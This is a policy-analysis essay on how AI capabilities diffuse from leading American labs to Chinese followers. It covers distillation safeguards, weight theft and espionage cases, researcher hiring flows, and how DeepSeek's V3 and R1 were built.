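On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the reasoning data that distillers get from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company restricts how reasoning can move between accounts, blocks requests that look like attempts to extract it, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI reported a similar improvement. Its testers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts before its changes and in under 1% afterward.

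These measures cost Anthropic money, possibly 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times article. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic turned away several trillion tokens of paid traffic, which fits the 2 to 5 trillion estimated from Lambert's rates. The measures also affect honest customers. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests it blocks, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake, and some developers have had to change their software. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Toner warned that stricter blocking could make American products less competitive.

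Anthropic measured the 90% to 99% reduction itself and says it doesn't know how long the defences will keep working. A large cut could also leave rivals with enough exchanges to be useful for training. If exchanges fell by 90% from the September total, 19 million would remain, more than Anthropic reported in February.

The defences protect reasoning better than finished work. When a model writes software, the customer has to see the code and usually the steps the model takes, such as editing files and running tests. A follower can train on the code and steps, check the code by running it, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. The defences may therefore be weakest in autonomous coding, which ChinaTalk considers the area where Chinese developers have copied most.

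One company's defences also do little if its competitors' are weaker, as Zhipu showed when it switched to another American model. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has copied the new skills into its own model and published the weights, the others can distil from that model freely. Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is close to impossible while American companies sell access to their models for use in other companies' software, and he doubts any leading laboratory will soon give up that business.

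Even partly blocking distillation could help the leader a lot. By IFP's figures, ending it altogether would eventually lengthen the American lead by 6.5 months, two to four times as much as doubling the leader's compute would. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with the tighter defences. If IFP is right, the Chinese lag should grow by a few months and then level off, because Chinese developers would still have their own compute and access to shared methods. If Gan's equation is closer to the truth and copying drives most of their progress, the lag should keep growing for as long as the defences hold.

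## Theft of model weights and trade secrets

Unlike a distiller, a thief who copies a model's weights gets all the model's skills, including those the developer blocks, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The thief can also generate as much training data as its chips allow, and the developer can't cut off access by closing an account.

CNAS points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights and that distillation gets around those defences. Theft also gets around defences against distillation, such as Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview to the public, which kept distillers away from the model but doesn't prevent someone from stealing its weights.

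### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A rival that steals a model's weights matches the leader at once, but only until the leader trains a better model, and the weights don't contain the methods for doing that. A rival that steals the leader's methods gains nothing until it trains a model with them, but they can improve every model it trains from then on. In Gan's equation, stealing weights cuts the capability gap to zero at once, while stealing methods raises *a*, the speed of the follower's own research.

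Take the follower in the worked example, which trails by six months and whose own research runs at about 20% of the leader's speed. Suppose it steals either the leader's weights or a set of methods that doubles the speed of its own research. On Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, the methods would have to be worth as much as quadrupling its research compute. If the leader keeps to its ordinary pace, the equation gives these lags:

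| Time since the theft | Lag after stealing weights | Lag after stealing methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.0 months |
| 6 months | 3.3 months | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 18 months | 5.5 months | 4.6 months |

A follower that steals the leader's weights draws level, then falls behind because at first it has nothing left to copy. After a year it is as far behind as if it had stolen the leader's methods instead, and from then on stealing the methods would have left it closer to the leader. But a few months level with the leader may be enough for a government that wants the model for attacks on foreign networks.

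A spy who keeps reporting new methods would instead raise the diffusion rate, δ. If δ rose by a third, the lag would settle at 4.5 months, then return to six after the leader caught the spy.

The table assumes that the stolen model doesn't speed up the thief's research. A model that could automate much of AI research would raise *a* as well, so stealing it would give the thief both the jump and the faster rate.

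### What the thief still needs

Running a stolen model takes chips, and training its successor takes far more. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Stolen weights would spare DeepSeek that training run, but the shortage would still limit its ability to run many copies or build the next model. Transformer adds that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. Even if DeepSeek stole that system and ran it on all its chips, it could do automated research at only about an eighth of OpenAI's scale.

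The thief also needs engineers who can get the model working on the thief's chips and who understand it well enough to improve it. The leading Chinese developers have such engineers. A criminal gang might manage to run the model but probably couldn't build a better one.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic programme shows how much a rival can gain from stolen plans when it has good scientists but lacks industrial capacity. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Britain's bomb project in 1941 and soon began passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, separately passed on information about the same design, and David Greenglass, a machinist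 there, supplied rough sketches of parts.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. Two years later, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that it saved one to two years. The Soviet test came 49 months after the American one, so by Holloway's estimate spying shortened the lag by between a fifth and a third.

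Most of the remaining time went into producing material for the bomb, which spies could not supply. The Soviet Union had very little uranium in 1945 and had to find and mine more, purify it, build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and build a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. Its first experimental reactor started up in December 1946 and its first production reactor in June 1948. Soviet scientists also checked the stolen results themselves, since the information could have been wrong or planted, and this used up some of the time that spying saved. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy, which suggests that a lack of materials had held them back more than a lack of ideas.

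Soviet atomic espionage is more like stealing AI methods than stealing model weights. The Soviet Union still had to build the bomb that Klaus Fuchs described, whereas a thief can run a stolen model on chips it already owns. The four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests are therefore a poor guide to how soon a stolen model would be useful. The parallel works better for the thief's next model, because a shortage of chips would slow its development much as a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet programme.

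### The Ding case

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved plans for its computers. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of the chips work as one supercomputer. The official description of the theft does not mention model weights.

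While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding took the kind of practical know-how that usually spreads slowly, but a computer built with it would still have needed thousands of advanced chips.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range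 was zero to six months, but the judge thought it didn't reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

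The prosecutors had to prove a theft but didn't have to prove that it improved any Chinese model, so we can't judge from the case how much the theft helped a follower.

### Cases at OpenAI and xAI

In a more recent case, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, on 9 October 2026. The complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder in a conference room where executives discussed sensitive research and business plans (The Tribune, *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*). Staff found it about two days later. According to a court filing, he had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

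These are allegations, and the charge is intercepting conversations, not stealing weights or spying for a government. If they are true, the recorder could have captured methods and plans, which can be valuable even without access to the model.

Companies in the same country also accuse each other of theft. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that xAI said a former xAI engineer had taken. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit, ruling that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

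### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

As of late 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. The court cases involve documents and conversations, and none has established that a government was behind the theft.

The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that no such theft has happened. A skilled thief may leave no trace, and a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), the security company Recorded Future judges that China will almost certainly keep using economic espionage to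 advance its AI industry. But that judgement concerns China's intentions and doesn't show that it has obtained any weights.

### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for judging how well a company protects its model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

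| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
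| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND team concluded that SL5 wasn't yet achievable and that companies would probably need government help to reach it. The top two levels matter most to the argument about racing when the feared thief is a major state, because a government that believed the leading company was close to a decisive capability would probably make theft a top priority.

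Outsiders can't place the laboratories on this scale with much confidence. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger protections with its Claude Opus 4 model, but said they were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in February 2025, recommended security at about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Both statements describe intended protection, which may differ from what a laboratory achieves.

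In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI during a security test and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). A company may guard its weights much more closely than its code, but a state would have far more people and money than a small firm running a test.

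Google is tightening its security by restricting where staff can go and having engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms without outside phones or computers, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines how a state might decide when to steal a model. OpenBrain, the scenario's leading American company, has security at about SL3. Chinese leaders think they can steal its weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its defences. They must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one, which risks OpenBrain improving its security first.

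They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, a model that has roughly tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. The American president responds by approving cyberattacks on the main Chinese developer. China has less compute and can't use the model on the same scale, but the country stays close enough that fear of China later shapes the American debate about slowing down.

This scenario is fiction written by forecasters, so it isn't evidence that such a theft will happen. It is useful because it shows Chinese leaders choosing when to steal. A thief that expects to succeed only once has reason to wait until the model is worth the attempt, so the absence of confirmed thefts doesn't rule out a serious one later.

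### A larger lead is worth more to a thief

A would-be thief has a reason to act if

*q* × *V* > *C*

where *q* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of what it would steal and *C* is the cost, including any punishment or retaliation. In the worked example, doubling the leader's speed eventually widens the gap from 6 to 13.5 months of ordinary progress. If *V* rises in proportion to the gap, it more than doubles. To keep theft no more attractive than before, the leader would have to cut the chance of success by more than half or more than double the cost. A year in prison for one engineer adds little to *C* for a government.

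Theft also changes *p*, the follower's gain from racing as a share of the leader's. Suppose the leader would reach some capability in month 24 without racing and in month 12 by racing. If the feared actor can steal each model a month after the leader builds it, it gets the capability in month 13 instead of month 25. Both sides gain 12 months, so *p* is one. Now suppose the feared actor would not steal from a slower leader and would reach the capability on its own in month 30, but steals from a racing leader because the prize is larger. It still gets the capability in month 13, which is now 17 months sooner, so *p* is about 1.4 and racing shrinks the lead from six months to one.

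The second case applies only if racing changes the thief's decision to steal. A government might already think a six-month gap justifies theft, and then racing would make no difference. A thief with few chips also can't make full use of a much larger model, so *V* may rise more slowly than the gap.

Racing makes the leader's weights more valuable to steal, but so does anything else that lengthens the lead. By IFP's figures, ending distillation would lengthen the American lead from 6.5 to 13 months, doubling the gap that a single theft could close. Chip controls also lengthen the lead, but they limit what a thief can do with a stolen model.

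Racing also leaves less time to improve security before the next, more valuable model exists. Strong security slows research because it limits who can see the work and where researchers can do it, so a company under pressure to stay ahead has a reason to delay security improvements just as theft becomes more attractive.

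## Published research, open models, job moves and the knowledge that something works

Rivals would still learn a good deal from an AI company even if nobody could steal from it. The company may publish research or model weights, its staff may take jobs elsewhere, and anyone who reads the news learns what its models can do. All of this is lawful, and better security would stop very little of it.

### Publications and open weights

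In November 2023 a model from 01.AI, an eight-month-old Chinese company, topped a ranking of open models. Some of its technology came from Meta's open-weight model Llama, according to a New York Times report that The Straits Times carried in February 2024. 01.AI had used Llama's architecture, the design of a model's parts and their connections. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, replied that most AI companies did the same. He said 01.AI had trained its model from scratch, and that its own data and algorithms were the main reasons it performed well.

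If Lee is right, 01.AI avoided having to design and test an architecture but still needed data, engineers and chips. A company that starts from published weights saves much more, because it also gets the results of the training run, and it can begin on the day the weights appear. Jenny Xiao, an investor in AI companies, said many Chinese companies were adapting Western models in this way because the ones they built from scratch "are not very good".

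None of this brought them to the frontier. More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told The New York Times that China was at least a year behind in generative AI, and Xiao put the gap at two to three years. Meta trailed OpenAI at the time, so companies that built on Llama were copying a follower. 01.AI is therefore an imperfect example of premise 3, that a leader's extra speed passes mostly to the follower. It built on Llama rather than the leader's newest work, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented the copying by guarding its own secrets.

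The leading American developers have since become much more closed. In an early case, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as proprietary and mostly opaque in their design. Even so, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* mentions that Anthropic accidentally leaked the full source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Apart from such accidents, a leader chooses what to publish, so it can speed up without publishing more.

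Chinese developers were also closer to the frontier in 2026 than those insiders believed in early 2024, even though the American leaders had published little in between. The leaders' new papers therefore probably didn't narrow the gap, though older ones may have kept helping.

Most of the openness at this level now comes from Chinese laboratories. With some exceptions, they have published details of their models, which lets them improve on one another's work faster, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. An advance that one Chinese developer makes or copies can therefore reach the others within months, whatever American companies do to protect their own secrets.

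### Hiring and tacit knowledge

Some skill is hard to write down, and economists call it tacit knowledge. An engineer who has watched many training runs go wrong may recognise the early signs of trouble in a new one without being able to state a rule. Researchers also remember ideas their company tried and dropped, which papers seldom mention. A rival can get this knowledge by hiring the people who have it.

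Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, tried to measure what such hiring is worth to American companies. From some 460 million job records for 2010 to 2023 they picked out about 1.2 million AI workers by the words in their job titles and descriptions, and traced their moves into 2,189 public companies. For each company they calculated an "AI pool":

AI pool = Σ *p*ᵢ × (share of AI workers in company *i*'s staff)

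where *p*ᵢ is the proportion of the AI recruits who came from company *i*. If three-quarters of a company's recruits came from a firm where 2% of staff work on AI, and the rest from a firm where 0.4% do, its pool is 1.6%. Wang and colleagues then tested whether companies with a larger pool had higher sales than their materials, capital and own staff would predict.

Spillovers from AI hiring made a small estimated contribution of about 0.5%, compared with 2% to 3% in earlier research on hiring other IT workers. The claim in the paper's summary that spillovers from AI hiring are two to three times as large comes from adjusting for the number of workers. AI workers made up about 0.2% of the workforce and IT workers about 2%. Dividing each effect by its share gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT, so the ratio is about two on these rounded figures. Each AI recruit seems to contribute more than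 another IT recruit does, although AI hiring as a whole had a smaller effect.

Wang and colleagues also found that the gains came from hiring from companies that had few layers of management and regularly ran experiments. That description would fit the leading AI laboratories. However, they measured flatness by dividing a company's staff by its number of management levels, capped at 12. A company of 120,000 people with 12 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up of 60 people with three levels scores 20, so the measure may mostly pick out large companies.

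None of this measures how much a laboratory's models improve when it hires from a rival. The outcome studied was sales, the companies were American and mostly far from the frontier, and strong companies may simply attract better recruits. Wang and colleagues tried to address the last problem using differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements, which bar staff from joining a competitor for some time after they leave, and the direction of the results held. California bans these agreements, so AI companies based there can't use them to stop researchers from joining a rival.

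### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

If Chinese developers depended on people trained by the leader, their staff should include many such people. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a research catalogue, to trace the affiliations over time of the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven papers.

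| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the researchers with known careers had never worked or studied outside China. Of the 49 with American experience in the first count, 31 had spent just one year there. Nine had stayed for five years or more, and six of them had since left.

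Zegart and Johnston nevertheless regard the American connection as a one-way transfer of knowledge to China, and some of the evidence supports them. In the update, the 80 people with American experience were the most cited in the group. DeepSeek's core also looks more international than the rest. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole recorded careers in China, though some of the others may just have incomplete records.

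The catalogue probably merges some people who share a name, since it gives some DeepSeek authors current posts at an American children's hospital and a drug company. Such errors add false foreign affiliations, so the true share with American experience may be lower. The author lists also include business staff and data labellers, so the figures don't describe researchers alone.

Even correct records would be weak evidence about racing. Most of these people were at universities, which would have taught them much the same if OpenAI had moved at half the speed. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, after internships at Google and Meta, and went back to China. That was three years before ChatGPT, so he took home excellent training but no secrets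 of the models that Moonshot's Kimi K3 would compete with in 2026.

### Recent moves between laboratories

People who leave a frontier laboratory take recent knowledge with them. A South Korean newspaper article from October 2026, *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, lists several who went to large Chinese companies.

| Researcher | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google, after 17 years | ByteDance, to head basic research | February 2025 |
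| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Tencent, as chief AI scientist | December 2025 |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba | Early 2026 |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI, earlier Google | Tencent | July 2026 |

Wu had worked on Google's Gemini models and Yao on two OpenAI products that carry out tasks on a computer or search the web. Both now run large groups, so what they learned can shape the work of hundreds of people. According to the same article, three recruiters told the Financial Times that they had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. The total is presumably higher, since these figures cover only the moves those recruiters arranged.

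Job moves then spread such knowledge inside China. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

When a follower hires from the leader, it plausibly gains some of the leader's extra speed. Recruits know the leader's methods only up to the day they left, so the faster the leader moves, the more each new recruit brings that the follower doesn't yet know. But recruits are few and arrive at irregular times, and a new team may need months to reproduce the methods they remember. Nobody has measured how much closer these hires brought Tencent or ByteDance to the frontier, and ByteDance's founder acknowledged in July 2026 that the company was falling behind.

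The wider supply of researchers has shifted more clearly towards China. The think tank Carnegie China found that 40.6% of leading AI researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% in 2022, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The sample was 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). About 57% of them had a first degree from China, and 69% of that group worked there, up from 57% in 2022.

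These figures count only people who publish, so part of the American decline could reflect secrecy if American companies let their best researchers publish less than before. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, emphasise instead that American strength in AI endures and rests on Chinese talent.

If more Chinese researchers stayed in China, its own research, *a* in Gan's equation, would grow stronger. A follower with a higher *a* depends less on diffusion and gains less when the leader speeds up. So growth in Chinese talent makes China a stronger rival but weakens the claim that racing drives its progress.

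### Knowing that an approach works

A company considering a new kind of model has to guess whether the approach will work. Once a rival has shown that it does, most of that risk disappears. Suppose a project costs $100 million, would be worth $500 million if it succeeds, and seems to have a 10% chance of success. The expected payoff is $50 million, less than the cost, so a sensible company doesn't start. If a rival's success raises the estimate to 60%, the expected payoff is $300 million and the company starts work, even though it has received no code, data or staff from the rival.

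DeepSeek may have started working on language models because of ChatGPT. AI Under Heaven quotes one unnamed source, described as familiar with the situation, who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company was looking for something important to do, and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. In this account, ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. The evidence is thin because it is one anonymous person's opinion about what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can check.

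ChatGPT's wider effect in China is better documented. The New York Times report from 2024 describes a rush into language models that the Chinese press called "the battle of 100 models". The companies that joined included a dairy company and a tutoring company. An engineering professor quoted in the report says that up to half of Chinese AI investment had previously gone into computer vision, which is useful for surveillance.

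The rush also shows that knowing something works gives a company a reason to start but little else. ChinaTechNews reports that by late 2026, recruiters thought only about a dozen companies in China could still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. The rest had seen the same demonstration but lacked the chips, money or people to continue.

A demonstration usually shows that something works but not how. If there are ten plausible methods and only one succeeds, a developer that tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average. Seeing a rival's finished product makes the search worth starting but doesn't shorten it. A developer that learns the right method from a paper or a recruit needs only one attempt. DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months, is the best-known case of a follower working out a method after seeing the result.

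This effect can give a follower almost all of the time that a leader gains by moving faster. Suppose a follower will not try an approach until it sees it succeed, and then needs eight months to copy it. If the leader demonstrates the approach in January instead of July, the follower finishes in September instead of the following March. Both gain six months, so *p*, the follower's gain as a share of the leader's, is 1. If the follower would have tried the approach on its own in April, it would have finished in December, so the early demonstration saves it only three months and *p* is 0.5.

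Seeing an approach work helps rivals most when they had doubted it. Chinese developers have been committed to language models for years. When American developers build another model the same way but with more chips, Chinese developers learn mainly that more chips still help, which is of little use to them if they are short of chips. A leader that races by trying something new therefore reveals more to rivals than one that races by spending more on a known method.

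Security can't stop rivals from learning that something works if the results are visible. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from distillers but announced what it could do, so every rival knew such a model was possible. To keep that secret, a company would have to hide its results too, but it needs them to attract customers and investors, which a secret government project wouldn't have to do.

### What American developers take from China

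American developers also use Chinese models to build their own. Graylin recounts that Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, presented Composer 2 as a model it had trained itself, but had actually fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (trained the finished model a little further). Another American developer, Thinking Machines, used several models, including Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware.

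Anyone may also download, use and modify DeepSeek's V4, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes. DeepSeek's efficiency methods are public too, and the largest American companies have the engineers to adopt them. Those companies don't describe how they build their models, so we can't tell how much they have adopted. Borrowing is harder to see when the developer is closed, so a list of known cases probably understates how much American companies borrow.

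People also move in this direction. Meta recently hired AI engineers from Alibaba, according to VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời*. InfoCom reports that the share of US-based researchers whose first degrees are from China rose by four percentage points in the latest period.

Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, concludes that open Chinese labs could become "subsidiary development arms" for American ones. He also doubts that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, since researchers in China publish over 40% of the world's AI papers. Paper counts are weak evidence for this, because most papers never affect a frontier model. The Cursor and Thinking Machines cases are better evidence that Americans borrow from China, but neither company is at the frontier, so the cases don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic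 depends on Chinese work.

Some of the borrowed ability may also have originally come from American models. Anthropic accused Moonshot of collecting millions of Claude's answers, so a company that trains on the outputs of Moonshot's Kimi may be getting some of Claude's skills indirectly. Once skills have passed through several models, it is nearly impossible to trace who contributed what.

In Gan's equation only the follower copies, but a small change lets the leader copy too. Suppose the leader picks up half of the follower's own research as it appears. In the worked example, that research runs at about 20% of the leader's speed, so the leader moves about 10% faster. The follower still ends up matching the leader's new speed. The gap grows from 6.0 to about 6.8 months of the leader's ordinary progress, but the calendar lag grows only from 6.0 to about 6.1 months. Sharing by the follower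 mostly makes both progress faster.

Absorbing the follower's published research also makes slowing down safer for the leader. A leader that absorbs none of it is eventually overtaken if it drops below 20% of its ordinary speed. A leader that absorbs half can slow to about 10% before that happens, but only while the follower keeps publishing.

### If the feared actor leads

Advocates of racing want to keep a feared developer from taking the lead. If followers learn from leaders, a trusted developer that fell behind would learn from the feared one, so second place would be less disastrous than the case for racing suggests. How much less depends on how open the feared leader is.

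Suppose the trusted side's own research runs at 80% of the feared leader's speed, which is plausible for a follower with far more chips than today's Chinese developers. At the worked example's diffusion rate of about 0.13 a month, it would trail by only 1.5 months. If the new leader's secrecy cut that rate to a fifth, the lag would be about 7.5 months. If nothing leaked, the trusted side would fall further behind every month.

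Chinese companies' openness today is a poor guide to how one of them would behave if it took the lead. Graylin attributes this openness to commercial motives. Alibaba released open models to bring customers to its cloud service, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to build a community of developers. Alibaba is already debating whether openness costs it too much revenue, and ByteDance's Doubao is closed. A leading company has less need to give its models away, and the Chinese government could also order it to stop.

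Hiring would also be harder to reverse. In 2025, 30 Chinese AI researchers were working in the United States for every researcher in China who had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). American companies could still recruit Chinese staff, but InfoCom reports that Beijing has adopted rules that let it bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they breach export controls in ways that threaten its industrial or technological security. The United States restricts who may come in, which does little to stop Chinese researchers from going home.

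A Chinese lead could therefore spread less to rivals than the American one does, so even someone who accepts that rivals learn from the leader has a reason to want to avoid it. The asymmetry is much weaker between two American companies. Someone who fears the leading company can expect a rival they trust to hire some of its staff and watch its releases, and in California neither company can use a non-compete agreement to stop people from leaving.

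## DeepSeek's results of 2025 as a test

DeepSeek published the weights and training method of its reasoning model R1, and later its cost, so outsiders can examine in unusual detail how a follower reproduced a leader's advance. People on both sides of the debate over whether Chinese AI depends on copying cite R1.

### Four months from o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek released V3, a conventional language model, in December 2024 and R1, built on the same pre-trained base, in January 2025. By then OpenAI had released the full o1, and DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with the version dated 17 December 2024.

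| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 (the next year's contest) | 22% | 75% | 80% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

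R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests, trailed slightly in science and was far behind in recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The 2025 AIME is a useful check because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, so the model couldn't have memorised the problems.

DeepSeek had a reasoning model earlier than the release dates suggest. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 partly on answers from an R1-series model. Some version of R1 was therefore working by December 2024, about three months after the release of o1-preview.

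### How V3 saved compute

V3 has 671 billion weights, not counting an extra module in the published file, but uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks each, called experts. In each of these layers, the model scores how well every expert suits the token, runs the best eight and adds up their outputs, with higher-scoring experts counting for more. Training cost depends mainly on the number of weights in use, so V3 costs far less to train than a model that uses all 671 billion for each token.

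This design, called a mixture of experts, works badly if the model sends most tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier designs penalised uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score that affects only which experts the model chooses. After every training step, the bonus falls for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones.

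DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed for attention, the step in which a language model relates a new token to the text before it. Models normally store two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and on long texts these take up a lot of memory. V3 stores a much shorter summary of each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and by having chips compute while they exchange data.

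### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded those whose final result was correct, and gave a separate reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek then calculated how much better or worse each answer was than the rest of its group:

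advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. The usual method needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate the reward an answer will probably earn. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't need this second model.

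Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The 71.0% in the earlier table on distillation comes from the first version of DeepSeek's paper.) Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

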